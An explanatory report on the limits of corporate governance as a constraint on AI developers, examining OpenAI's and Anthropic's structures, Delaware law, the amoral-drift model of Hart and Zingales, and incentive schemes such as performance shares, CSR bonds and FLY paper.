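# Can corporate governance constrain AI developers if it depends on public-spirited employees, investors and founders?

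## The argument and the legal background it assumes

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who controls a company and to whom they answer. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have deliberately departed from the usual rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later placed a nonprofit board above its profit-making business. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, gave the power to elect a majority of its board to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Both sets of founders reasoned that a board under less pressure from investors would take more care over externalities, the costs (or benefits) of a firm's activity to people outside it.

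In 2025 the Harvard Law Review published *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in its survey of AI and the law, which argues that such arrangements have a ceiling. Governance can do no more than the people who supply a company's labour, money and leadership will support. Its promise is "bounded by its reliance on prosocial corporate actors", a prosocial actor being an employee, investor or founder willing to give up some money to spare others harm. The chapter makes the case in a few closing sentences. Spelled out, and with the point about scarce resources brought in from its earlier pages, the argument runs:

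1. Corporate governance works through people. A charter can name a purpose, but directors, staff and investors have to carry it out.
2. An AI developer cannot do without scarce researchers, large amounts of capital and computing power.
3. Some of the people and firms that supply these doubt that AI is dangerous, or prefer higher returns.
4. Those suppliers can take their work or money to a less constrained firm, meaning one whose governance makes it forgo fewer profitable but risky actions.
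5. So if AI does pose serious threats to society, citizens should not rely on private ordering, the rules that people set for themselves by charter, contract or trust.

The conclusion depends on how large the risks are, so a reader who thinks they are small could accept every premise and still want no new law. The chapter's last footnote quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who thinks good governance can help during a transition while government takes up its own role, so the chapter does not treat governance as useless.

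Even if some suppliers leave, private ordering will not necessarily fail. A constrained firm needs only enough researchers and investors to keep up with its rivals. If a fifth of the best researchers preferred a cautious employer and only one such employer existed, it might have no trouble hiring. The chapter comes closest to showing that private ordering will fail when it discusses capital. Startups cannot sell shares to the general public, so they depend on wealthy individuals and institutions, and only some of those will accept a lower return for a social purpose. But the chapter does not estimate how many investors or researchers would make such a sacrifice. How much people will give up and how readily they move are empirical questions.

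The argument also treats two different failures as one. A constrained firm may give up its commitments to keep its suppliers, which is roughly what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift, the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. Or the firm may keep its commitments and fall behind while the risky work continues elsewhere. The chapter mostly discusses the first failure. It attributes the pressure less to ordinary shareholders than to "superstakeholders", employees or suppliers who are indispensable to the firm and also hold a large stake in its future profit.

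The chapter's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The chapter acknowledges that outsiders may never fully understand what happened and that its own account "can only speculate". Staff may have acted to protect the value of their shares, but they gave a different reason at the time. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes the open letter in which nearly all of them accused the board of incompetence and of undermining the company's mission. Because their motive is uncertain, the episode is a useful illustration of the argument but weaker evidence for it. The strength of the chapter's claims varies accordingly. Its introduction promises to explain why governance tools "have failed, and will continue to fail", while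 its conclusion says only that drift "may still be inevitable".

### Boards, duties and equity pay

The premise that governance works through people gets much of its support from company law, which gives directors wide freedom and outsiders few ways to hold them to a purpose. The relevant law is mostly Delaware's, because OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic and Anthropic's trust are all organized there.

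Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages a corporation or directs those who do. Shareholders own the company and elect the directors. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without cause. Founders can change this arrangement in the certificate of incorporation, or charter. For example, a charter may give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

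Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms, which buy part of a young company in the hope of a large gain, routinely ask for board seats along with preferred shares, which pay out before other shares. As a group, these firms often hold most of the votes, which gives them a say over who runs the company and whether to sell it. A founder may instead want a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put the company's social purpose ahead of its investors' profit. The founder can use a special class of shares to give board seats to someone with no money at stake.

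Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's website, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and to set aside their personal interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, though courts step in only for gross negligence. Loyalty also includes following the charter and obeying the law, so a director may not have the company break a statute because doing so would be profitable. A safety policy that the board adopted by vote is a weaker constraint than the charter or a statute, since the board can normally drop it by another vote.

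Courts apply these duties through the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, took due care and acted in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. The rule protects a board whether it releases a lucrative product or holds it back because it might be dangerous. According to the chapter, directors of an ordinary corporation who take the public's interests into account already have most of the legal protection that special corporate forms offer. In practice, the law seldom requires a board to maximize profit or to sacrifice it. Votes, funding and the threat of resignations settle much of what the law leaves open.

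Equity pay raises the stakes of those threats. Startups have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay scarce staff, and sometimes suppliers, partly in shares. Someone paid only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, because they would lose their job if a gamble failed but earn nothing extra if it succeeded. An employee with shares would gain from the success. Those gains can be large. The chapter reports that an employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

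### Nonprofit parents, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. It becomes a nonprofit parent when it controls a profit-making subsidiary. Investors and employees hold equity in the subsidiary, but the parent's board keeps final control. Of the forms described here, this one formally gives the mission the highest priority, because the parent's directors need not weigh it against anyone's financial return.

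The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. None of the three takes priority. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in that decision. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

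Even a board that failed to balance at all would face mild consequences. *The Delaware Way* explains that a charter may free directors from personal money damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter says it does. So if a PBC's charter contains that waiver, a director who neglects the mission but has no conflict will normally pay no damages personally.

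In a trust, trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people's benefit. Usually there are beneficiaries, who can sue a careless trustee. A purpose trust has a declared aim and need not have any beneficiary. This suits an aim such as the good of humanity but leaves open who will watch the trustees. Delaware gives that job to an "enforcer". Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which became law in August 2025 and applies to both older and new trusts, the trust document can appoint the enforcer. If it appoints nobody, or the last appointee can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, the state court that hears such cases, appoints one.

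### Who may sue over the purpose

The table shows, for each legal structure, who can sue if the organization neglects its stated purpose. The entry for nonprofits is based on *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which describes Delaware law as of early 2025. The other entries are based on the statutes.

| Legal form | Who may sue | Who may not |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | Its own directors and the state attorney general | Donors, employees and the general public |
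| PBC | Shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth where that is less | Smaller shareholders, and customers, employees or members of the public who own no shares |
| Purpose trust | The enforcer | People whose only interest is the one they share with the general public |

A person with a more particular interest in a trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the trust document rules that out. The document may also give one person the exclusive right to sue.

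The PBC form adds a public purpose but also limits which shareholders can sue. The chapter gives the threshold in a footnote as 2% or $2 million of shares, but the Delaware Code offers the $2 million option only to shareholders of listed companies. In a private company worth $80 billion, 2% would be $1.6 billion, so only the largest investors could sue alone. If the company listed on a stock market, anyone with $2 million of its stock could sue. In an ordinary corporation, a stockholder of any size may bring a derivative suit, which a shareholder files on the company's behalf, as the law textbook on Open Casebook points out.

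Those who can sue often have little reason to. Anthropic's legal advisers say that its trust agreement lets the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders sue the trustees. The chapter describes this as odd, because stockholders might sue trustees who damage the company but presumably would not sue trustees who approve an unsafe but profitable strategy. PBC shareholders are in much the same position. Apart from a nonprofit's own directors, the attorney general is therefore the clearest representative of the public in any of these arrangements, but only where there is a nonprofit to supervise. People injured by an AI product may still sue over their own losses, but such a suit does not enforce the company's mission.

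A company's mission can also be enforced without a lawsuit. A nonprofit or trust that can elect and dismiss directors can replace a board that has lost interest in the mission, so these structures could do more than the list of permitted plaintiffs suggests. But someone has to cast those votes, possibly against the wishes of the staff and of the investors who fund the company. Enforcement therefore still depends on whether particular people are willing to act.

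### Three tests of a reliable constraint

The chapter never states how firm a constraint would have to be before society could rely on it, so this report uses three tests of its own. A constraint is reliable if it holds when it is expensive, survives the departure of the people who set it up, and affects rivals that never adopted it.

A firm's restraint is better evidence that its governance constrains it when the restraint hurts the business in ways outsiders can see, such as a lost contract, an investor who walked away, or a delay that let a competitor move ahead. Restraint proves little when a firm postpones a product few customers wanted or adopts a policy forbidding nothing it had planned to do, because the firm would have behaved the same way under any governance. A firm that rewrites its rule when the rule begins to cost money doesn't provide this evidence, even if it followed its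 own amendment procedure exactly.

Departures matter because a founder with strong convictions and enough votes can restrain a company for years, but having such a founder is a matter of luck, and the next chief executive may not share those convictions. Legal forms should help here, since the rights attached to a class of shares remain when people leave. Any assessment of these forms should check whether successors who did not choose the constraint, and who might be richer without it, still use those rights as the founders intended.

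How much the effect on rivals matters depends on the harm in question. The chapter covers biased systems, copyright disputes, loss of privacy, the use of AI for terrorism, disinformation and oppression, and catastrophe, in which a system more capable than people harms humanity in pursuit of some goal. A firm that makes its hiring software less biased treats applicants more fairly, whatever its competitors do. But one firm's restraint does little to prevent catastrophe if a less constrained rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later. Restraint can still spread without legislation, for instance if customers or researchers come to favour the careful firm and others copy it. The test of effect on rivals nonetheless leans towards public rules, meaning the statutes, regulations and official orders that bind every developer they cover, willing or not. The tests of expense and departure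 apply to public rules as well, since legislatures can repeal a statute once compliance becomes expensive, and the officials who enforce it eventually leave.

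## Theory of pressure inside the firm

Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" to describe how, in their model, a company can turn harmful even though most of its shareholders would vote against the change. The Harvard Law Review chapter applies the term to AI developers, where the pressure comes from different people and works differently.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) responds to the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that executives should make as much money as law and ethical custom allow, and leave good works to individuals and government. Hart and Zingales agree with him about corporate gifts to charity, since shareholders could give the money themselves. They disagree when the same act produces both the profit and the damage, and nobody can cheaply undo the damage. If Walmart's shareholders worry about mass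 shootings, for example, stopping the sale of high-capacity magazines may do more good than paying out the profits from those sales for shareholders to spend on gun control.

### Why shareholders sell a company they would vote to keep clean

The model gives a company two options. The "dirty" action earns more profit than the "clean" one but harms outsiders. Each person puts a weight between 0 and 1, written λ, on harm for which they feel responsible. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

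λ > (profit if dirty − profit if clean) ÷ harm

Suppose a company has a million shares, each worth $100 if the company stays clean. Going dirty would add $10 million to its value, or $10 a share, and do $50 million of harm. A sole owner would refuse to go dirty if the weight she gave to harm, relative to her own money, were above a threshold of 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. The owners in this example all use a weight of 0.5. A sole owner with that weight would refuse, because she would count the harm as a $25 million loss, which is more than the $10 million gain.

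Now suppose the company has thousands of small shareholders, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $105 for every share. He announces that once he holds a majority, he will force out everyone else at $101. A holder of 100 shares would earn a premium of $500 by selling. If she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, she feels a cost of $250 ($25 million ÷ 100,000), so she sells. If she held out and the bid succeeded, she would get $101 a share instead of $105. If she held out and it failed, she would have missed the chance to sell at $105 and buy her shares back at $100. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder gets the company.

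This example simplifies the model, in which people also feel responsible only in proportion to their stake. She owns one ten-thousandth of the company, so her felt cost at those odds would be two and a half cents. Hart and Zingales assume that she votes as if her vote will be decisive, since it matters only then. She compares $1,000 of extra profit with $2,500 of felt harm and votes for the clean action. So she would vote against the dirty plan but sell her shares to the man who intends to carry it out.

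Takeovers work less well for turning a dirty company clean. A public-spirited buyer would have to pay $110 a share for a company whose shares would be worth $100 once it was cleaned up. Hart and Zingales assume that people get no lasting satisfaction from preventing harm, so nobody volunteers to lose the $10 million. They also assume that people feel responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to stop. As partial support, they cite a field study in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door when warned that a fundraiser might come.

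Different moral assumptions change the result. A shareholder who followed Kant's rule of acting only as everyone could act would feel responsible however small her chance of changing the outcome, and would refuse to sell. Someone who felt as guilty about harm she failed to prevent as about harm she caused might buy a dirty company to clean it up, but in this example only if she already owned more than 40% of it.

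Hart and Zingales acknowledge that such takeovers have become harder. Delaware courts are now less willing to let a bidder force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies have also adopted "poison pills", defences that in effect make a bidder win a shareholder vote first. Activist hedge funds, which buy a small stake and press for changes, also need other shareholders' votes. Hart and Zingales think the drift may persist because directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximize the share price.

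The Etsy case suggests that the right to vote is weaker protection than this implies. Etsy, an online marketplace, had advertised its concern for its staff and sellers. *Corporate Finance for Social Good* (Lund, 2021) recounts how investors complained that the company was inefficient and too little focused on sales growth. A new chief executive then let its certification as a socially responsible business lapse, put pressure on sellers and cut many staff perks. The board gave way to avoid an expensive contest over directors' seats, without finding out what most shareholders wanted. The paper also cites research finding that chief executives whose spending on social responsibility coincided with a fall in the share price were 84% more likely to lose their jobs than counterparts who did not spend this way. That is a correlation, but it would make a cautious executive hesitate to spend on social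 responsibility.

### From small shareholders to superstakeholders

In a private company with few shareholders, the takeover problem nearly disappears. Suppose five people each own a fifth of the company in the example, and the bidder needs three of them to sell. If four of them are each as likely to sell as not, the fifth owner has a 3 in 8 chance of deciding the outcome. Her premium would be $1 million, but her felt cost would be about $9.4 million, or about $1.9 million if she feels responsible only in proportion to her stake, so she refuses either way. Hart and Zingales therefore expect private companies to give more weight than public ones to the harm they cause.

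The choice also depends on who the owners are. A venture capital fund that gives harm a weight of less than 0.2 would choose the dirty action even knowing that it was responsible. These funds also spread their money across many companies in the hope that one or two will succeed spectacularly, so they have reason to favour risky strategies. A founder can respond by keeping votes away from them, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this left both companies exposed to employees and suppliers, who can exert pressure without votes because the company cannot operate without them.

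The example shows how such people can override a well-meaning board. Suppose the board counts harm at half weight and has refused the dirty action, and key staff threaten to leave. The board will hold out only if their departure would cost the company less than $15 million, the difference between the $25 million of harm it counts and the $10 million of profit it is giving up. In a company worth $100 million, staff whose departure would destroy more than 15% of its value could therefore get their way. A board that counted harm in full would hold out against a loss of up to $40 million. A nonprofit board has no profits of its own to lose, but it too needs researchers to pursue its mission.

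Suppliers can have the same power. According to the chapter, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft therefore had the means to apply pressure, and its claim on OpenAI's profits gave it a reason to do so.

The chapter's assumption that equity pay makes staff favour profit does not follow from Hart and Zingales's model, because the size of a person's stake cancels out in their formula. Someone with 1% of the company gains ten times as much from the dirty action as someone with 0.1%, but also feels ten times as responsible, so the two vote alike. The chapter's conclusion requires an engineer's sense of responsibility to depend on something other than her shareholding, such as the work she did. Suppose she would give up $50,000 to avoid taking part in the dirty project. She would oppose it if she held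 0.1% of the company and stood to gain $10,000, but support it if she held 1% and stood to gain $100,000. This assumption seems more realistic for employees, since few people would feel ten times guiltier after receiving ten times as many shares. Hart and Zingales tied responsibility to shareholding so that concern about harm would not overwhelm a small shareholder's interest in profit.

How staff apply pressure also matters. An engineer who signs a petition for the profitable option benefits only if her signature changes the outcome, in which case it also helps cause the harm. A prosocial engineer would decline to sign, just as she would vote against the plan. Accepting a better-paid job elsewhere is more like selling to the bidder, because she gets the higher pay whatever happens to her old employer, and one departure will seldom decide the company's future. A company could therefore lose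 its staff one at a time even if most of them would have voted for restraint. A joint threat to leave, such as the one at OpenAI in November 2023, has elements of both a petition and an individual departure.

Indispensable staff can also use their power to hold a company to its mission. They have leverage because they are hard to replace, but their pay and convictions determine how they use it. The superstakeholder argument is therefore strongest where staff have large shareholdings and doubt that the product is dangerous, and much weaker where they joined because of the mission.

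### Votes and charter clauses

Hart and Zingales suggest several ways for a founder to keep a company clean. One is dual-class shares, which let the founder sell most of the company while keeping most of the votes, as the founders of Google and Facebook did. A bidder could then buy a majority of the shares without gaining control. But this works only if the founder remains prosocial, as must anyone who later inherits or buys the special shares. The shares also don't stop employees from leaving. A founder with every vote would face the same $15 million limit as the board in the example, unless enough employees cared about the mission to turn down better offers.

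A founder could instead entrench a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales think this works well in charitable foundations, where the main decision is who should receive the money. A business also needs competent managers, and an entrenched board makes bad ones hard to remove.

Their preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on major policy questions. Voting avoids the takeover problem because nobody earns a premium for choosing the dirty action, but it protects the mission only if at least half the votes belong to people whose concern for harm exceeds the threshold. An AI developer could also let its staff vote. Under Anthropic's charter as the chapter describes it, common stockholders, who are typically founders and employees, elect one of five directors, so staff have some influence on the board but don't control it.

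The founder could also write the clean choice into the charter. That choice is clear in the model, but nobody can list in advance every decision that a real AI developer will face. Tallarita, writing about Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission, accepts that a contract can ban particular transactions, such as selling the company's technology to profit-making firms or giving executives stock options. But no contract can specify which chief executive to hire, when to dismiss her, or how to balance business and social needs in a particular case. He adds that a company with too many fixed rules could not compete in a fast-moving field.

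Charters therefore tend to state a general purpose and leave the board to interpret it. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts would enforce such a statement, because they rarely second-guess directors even in ordinary companies. A general clause needs prosocial directors and, if they fail, someone with both the right and a reason to sue. Tallarita would like companies to give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and a financial incentive to use it, so that enforcement would not depend on goodwill. He concedes that the problem may have no solution.

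### Making restraint pay

Other remedies accept that people respond to money and try to change what they are paid for. The chapter considers performance share units, which pay employees a number of shares that depends on results, typically over three years. An AI developer could grant more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if accidents occurred. The staff would not have to be prosocial, but whoever set the goals and measured the results would have to be honest and independent. The chapter suggests an outside body similar to Anthropic's trust for this role, since a board that had drifted from the mission might set easy targets.

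Safety-linked pay would have to be large to deter risky releases. Suppose a release would add $100,000 to the value of an engineer's shares and has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, with a 50% chance that the accident comes to light within three years. She has a 5% chance of losing her safety-linked pay, so that pay must exceed $2 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Existing schemes are far smaller. Lund cites a 2019 report that environmental and social measures made up about 5% of incentive pay on average at the few companies that used them, and the chapter cites research finding that executives nearly always meet such targets. Penalties for accidents would also give staff a reason to conceal them. Longer waiting periods would cover more harms that emerge slowly but, according to the chapter, would deter recruits.

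Lund proposed corporate social responsibility (CSR) bonds, which bring in money from outside the company. Donors lend a company the cost of doing something specific for the public. They forgive the loan if the company does it; otherwise, the company repays them with penalty interest. Lund imagines a power company that could install pollution scrubbers for $150 million but would recover only $70 million through a better reputation and more productive staff. Donors could cover the remaining $80 million. Only the donors would need to be prosocial, and Lund notes that Americans give away about $300 billion a year.

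The two theories disagree about whether donors would come forward. In Hart and Zingales's theory, shareholders would not pay to stop harm they do not feel responsible for. Lund expects people and foundations to pay for results they value, and the scale of charitable giving at least partly supports her. She acknowledges that donors may wait for others to contribute. They may also pay for something the company would have done anyway, or encourage companies to behave badly in the hope of a payment. When she wrote, nobody had used the bonds.

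This design works less well for a safety mission than for a scrubber, because an inspector can check whether a scrubber is there, but "responsible development" is as hard to define in a bond as in a charter. The penalty is also fixed, while the profit from breaking the commitment can grow. Suppose donors lend the company in the earlier example $10 million, repayable with a $2 million penalty. Choosing the dirty product would earn it $10 million but cost it $12 million, so it stays clean. If the dirty product later became worth $100 million, the company would repay the loan and go ahead. The bond would then fail the first of the three tests, because it would stop working when restraint became expensive.

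The law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean designed "flexible low-yield" (FLY) paper to deal with distrust between founders and socially minded investors. As they explain in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Creative Financing for Social Enterprise*, each side fears that the other will abandon the mission for money. Investors who buy FLY paper make long-term loans at below-market rates, which shows that they value more than profit. If the founder sells the company, the investors can convert the debt into shares on favourable terms and take part of the proceeds.

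Suppose the company in the example also owes $10 million in FLY paper, convertible into a fifth of its shares. If the owners sell to the bidder, the debt turns into shares and the company is worth $120 million. The original owners receive four-fifths of that, or $96 million, which is less than the $100 million their shares had been worth. They would sell only if going dirty gained more than $15 million, so FLY paper, like the bond, deters owners only when the gain is moderate.

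Brakman Reiser and Dean acknowledge that FLY paper also gives lenders no remedy if managers gradually put profit first without triggering the conversion, though a contract could add further triggers, such as excessive pay for the founder. An AI developer that let staff sell shares from time to time would have to exempt those sales from the triggers. The lenders must also be public-spirited enough to accept a low return, and there may be few such lenders. Impact Entrepreneur, a publication on socially motivated investment, treats FLY paper as an example of the gap between designing a financial instrument and getting the market to adopt it.

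The chapter suggests that AI developers could use money from both instruments to pay staff and suppliers in cash rather than shares, so that neither group would become superstakeholders. Brakman Reiser and Dean, however, expect companies to keep issuing shares alongside FLY paper, particularly to attract and keep key staff. If they are right, FLY paper would leave the most important superstakeholders in place.

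Cash pay still leaves an employee with an interest in the company's survival. A harmful product that brought in steady revenue would make her job more secure. Cash pay removes her share in a risky success, but she still needs some concern for outsiders to object to a safe profit made at their expense. The company also needs lenders or donors who accept a low return, at least until it can pay salaries from its own revenue or borrow on ordinary terms. And it must find capable people willing to give up the chance of a fortune elsewhere. Some would accept this because they care about the mission, others because they dislike risk.

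### Whether shares also make staff careful

Equity pay may also encourage caution. Someone who owns part of a company loses money if a scandal or accident ruins it. Employees are especially exposed because they may have much of their wealth in one company, while a venture fund can spread its investments over many. Staff in a private company may have to wait years for a chance to sell. Socially responsible behaviour can also be profitable. Lund cites studies suggesting that it can reduce the costs of borrowing and litigation and the risk of a boycott.

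Hart and Zingales describe a case that shows the strength and limits of this reply. Martin Shkreli, then chief executive of the drug company Turing, raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fiftyfold and claimed that his duty to shareholders was to make as much money as possible. They point out that he could have refused to raise the price on the ground that the damage to the company's reputation would be disastrous, as it turned out to be. He raised it even though this financial argument for restraint was available to him.

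Even a shareholder who calculates correctly takes too little care when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose the $50 million of harm in the example is the average result of a 5% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $1 billion and leaves the shares worthless. If the company goes ahead, shareholders have a 95% chance of owning a company worth $110 million, so their shares are worth $104.5 million on average. That is more than the $100 million they have now, so those who care only about money will take the risk. They would hold back only if the chance of ruin were above about 9%.

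By the same arithmetic, shareholders become more careful as a company becomes more valuable, unless the possible gain grows along with it. If the company were worth $1 billion, a 1% chance of ruin would be enough to put them off a $10 million gain.

Shares therefore give staff a reason to care about harms that customers, courts or regulators will soon trace to the company, such as a biased product or a breach of copyright. They give staff much less reason to care about harms that appear after they have sold their shares, or that nobody can trace to one developer. A shareholder also loses the same amount whether a catastrophe costs outsiders $1 billion or $100 billion, because nobody can lose more than the value of their shares.

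## Theory of competition between constrained and less constrained firms

Even a company whose owners and staff all support its mission has to compete for employees and money with firms that accept fewer constraints. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that some researchers and investors will prefer those firms. Whether the constrained firm survives depends on whether it can still attract as many people and as much money as a developer needs to stay in the business.

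A "compensating wage difference" is the extra pay that makes a worker indifferent between an unattractive job and an attractive one. Night shifts pay more than day shifts for this reason. Work that troubles people's consciences can also pay more, so a firm with a mission can hire for less, provided that enough people share its mission.

### How researchers sort between two firms

Suppose the industry has 100 researchers. Each would produce $10 million a year at a less constrained firm and $8 million at a constrained one, which turns down some profitable work. Competition for staff raises each researcher's pay to the value of their output. Thirty of the researchers would give up as much as $3 million a year to work where safety comes first, and the other seventy would give up nothing.

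The thirty will accept the $2 million difference in pay, so they work for the constrained firm and the other seventy work for its less constrained competitor. The thirty therefore pay for the constraint, giving up $60 million a year in total. They would leave if the constraint reduced what each of them produces to less than $7 million.

Now suppose that work on the most capable systems takes at least 50 people. The constrained firm has only 30, so it drops out. If there were 60 prosocial researchers instead of 30, the rival would have only 40 and would drop out instead. Its 40 researchers would then presumably take $8 million at the constrained firm rather than earn nothing, and a large minority of that firm's staff would not care about its mission.

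Suppose there are thirty prosocial researchers, as in the original example, and thirty people are enough for frontier work. Then both firms survive. The constrained firm keeps its staff and its principles, but its rival, with seventy people, does what it would have done anyway. This arrangement passes the test of surviving expense, up to a point, but fails the test of affecting rivals.

The outcome depends on the number of other researchers as well as the number of prosocial ones. The constrained firm survives if there are enough prosocial researchers to reach the minimum scale, but it stops the rival only if there are too few other researchers for the rival to reach that scale. As frontier work requires fewer people, a careful firm becomes easier to run but less able to influence the others.

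Outside money can also rescue a rival that is short of staff. In the case with sixty prosocial researchers, the rival needs ten more people. Each would move for slightly more than $11 million, which is the $8 million they earn now plus the $3 million that is the most they would give up to stay. The rival would lose about $10 million a year if it paid that to only the ten newcomers, or about $50 million if all fifty staff demanded the same. Investors who expected the frontier to be worth billions would cover such a loss.

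Prosocial researchers whose own firm has failed could leave the field rather than work for the rival. In the original example this would change nothing, because the rival needs fifty people and has seventy. The replacement excuse, that refusing to do harm is pointless because someone else will do it, would be correct. If frontier work took eighty people, the excuse would be false, because the rival would need at least ten of the thirty prosocial researchers.

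### Ethical investors and the cost of capital

Investors sort in a similar way. Suppose a frontier developer needs $20 billion, and investors expect a return of 10% a year from the less constrained firm and 8% from the constrained one. The constrained firm has to find investors willing to forgo a total of $400 million a year in expected returns. If staying at the frontier later cost $100 billion, they would have to forgo $2 billion a year. A constrained firm that could easily raise enough money at one stage of the industry may therefore be unable to do so at the next, even if no one's convictions have changed.

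Ethical investors might also try to hold the rival back by refusing to fund it. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled this for pollution. When ethical investors avoid polluters' shares, the remaining investors must bear all the risk of owning them, and will do so only at a lower price. That raises the polluters' cost of capital, the return a company must offer before investors will fund it. A polluter cleans up once this penalty exceeds the cost of reform. With numbers the economists considered realistic, ethical investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reformed. At the time, ethical investors controlled at most 10%.

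More recent estimates of the penalty are tiny. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, put it at 0.44 basis points, or less than half of one hundredth of a percentage point. Their model covers a single period in which all investors like high returns and dislike risk, but some refuse to own "dirty" companies. Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides of the same title give the formula:

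extra cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × dirty share of the market × (ethical investors' wealth ÷ other investors' wealth) × (1 − correlation²)

The market risk premium, the additional return that shares pay over safe assets, is about 6%. Dirty companies made up 27% of the market, and ethical funds held about 2% of the money in mutual funds. The returns of dirty and clean companies moved together so closely (a correlation of 0.93) that other investors could swap clean shares for dirty ones with hardly any change in their risk, and needed hardly any discount to do so. Even if ethical investors held 33% of the money, the highest estimate in the slides, the penalty would be only about 0.1 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% to have a significant effect.

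The penalty for an AI developer could differ from the penalty for the large portfolios of listed companies in this calculation. If investors regarded frontier AI as unlike anything else they could buy, the correlation would be lower, which would raise the penalty. With no correlation, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.03 percentage points when ethical investors hold 2% of the money and about 0.8 percentage points when they hold 33%. But a single developer would also be a much smaller share of the market than 27%, and that would reduce the penalty. The formula also assumes that anyone can buy the shares that others refuse, but a private company that raises billions from a few large backers might have trouble replacing one of them.

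In the model in *Stochastic Social Preferences* (Dangl, Halling and colleagues, 2025), companies change their investment plans when investors' tastes change. Because the companies adapt, share prices need not move much, so a small shift in taste can have a large effect on what companies do while barely changing their cost of capital. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) presents data on what companies believe their cost of capital to be. Green and polluting companies perceived the same cost before 2016, but green companies perceived a lower one afterwards. Concern about the climate surged among investors and governments in those years, so ethical investment alone may not explain the change.

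Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that ethical investors fund projects that would otherwise lose money, because those projects would not go ahead without them. If ethical investors refuse to fund a profitable project, someone else usually will. In AI, prosocial investors can therefore do more by keeping a constrained developer at the frontier than by shunning its rival. As with the thirty researchers, though, supporting the constrained developer does not by itself restrain the rival.

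### Leaving or voting

Selling shares, quitting a job and boycotting a product are forms of what the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) called exit. His term voice means staying and pressing the company to change, for instance by voting. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where each firm either harms the public or pays to avoid the harm. People again put a weight λ on harm to others, but the model drops Hart and Zingales's earlier assumption that people feel responsible only in proportion to their shareholding.

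Voting works well in this model. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance, but it polluted the Ohio River instead, at an estimated cost to society of $350 million. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost about 19 cents if DuPont had chosen incineration. Almost any concern for others would have led such a person to vote for it. If most shareholders are like this, a majority vote produces the best result for society, and all shareholders share the cost, including those who voted against.

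Large shareholders are more reluctant to give up profit to avoid pollution. One family held about 20% of DuPont and would have lost $3.8 million if the company had not polluted. In the model, the family would have preferred pollution unless its λ was above about 0.01. Broccardo and colleagues stress that this is hypothetical, since they have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

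This result makes the worry about superstakeholders more plausible than it was under the earlier model, in which the size of a person's stake did not affect her vote. In the previous section's example, a company could gain $10 million by doing $50 million of harm. Under the new assumptions, an employee of that company with a λ of 0.01 votes against the harmful plan if she owns less than about 4% of the company, and for it if she owns more. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, had already drawn the general conclusion that even a manager with stock options would be too reluctant to reduce pollution.

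Exit does worse because selfish investors buy the shares that ethical investors sell. If a certain fraction of investors refuse to own dirty firms, the number of firms that become clean is

fraction × number of firms − fraction × (1 − fraction) × K

where K is larger when cleaning up is expensive and when other investors are more willing to take on risk. With 100 firms and a K of 50, a refusal by 10% of investors makes only five or six firms clean.

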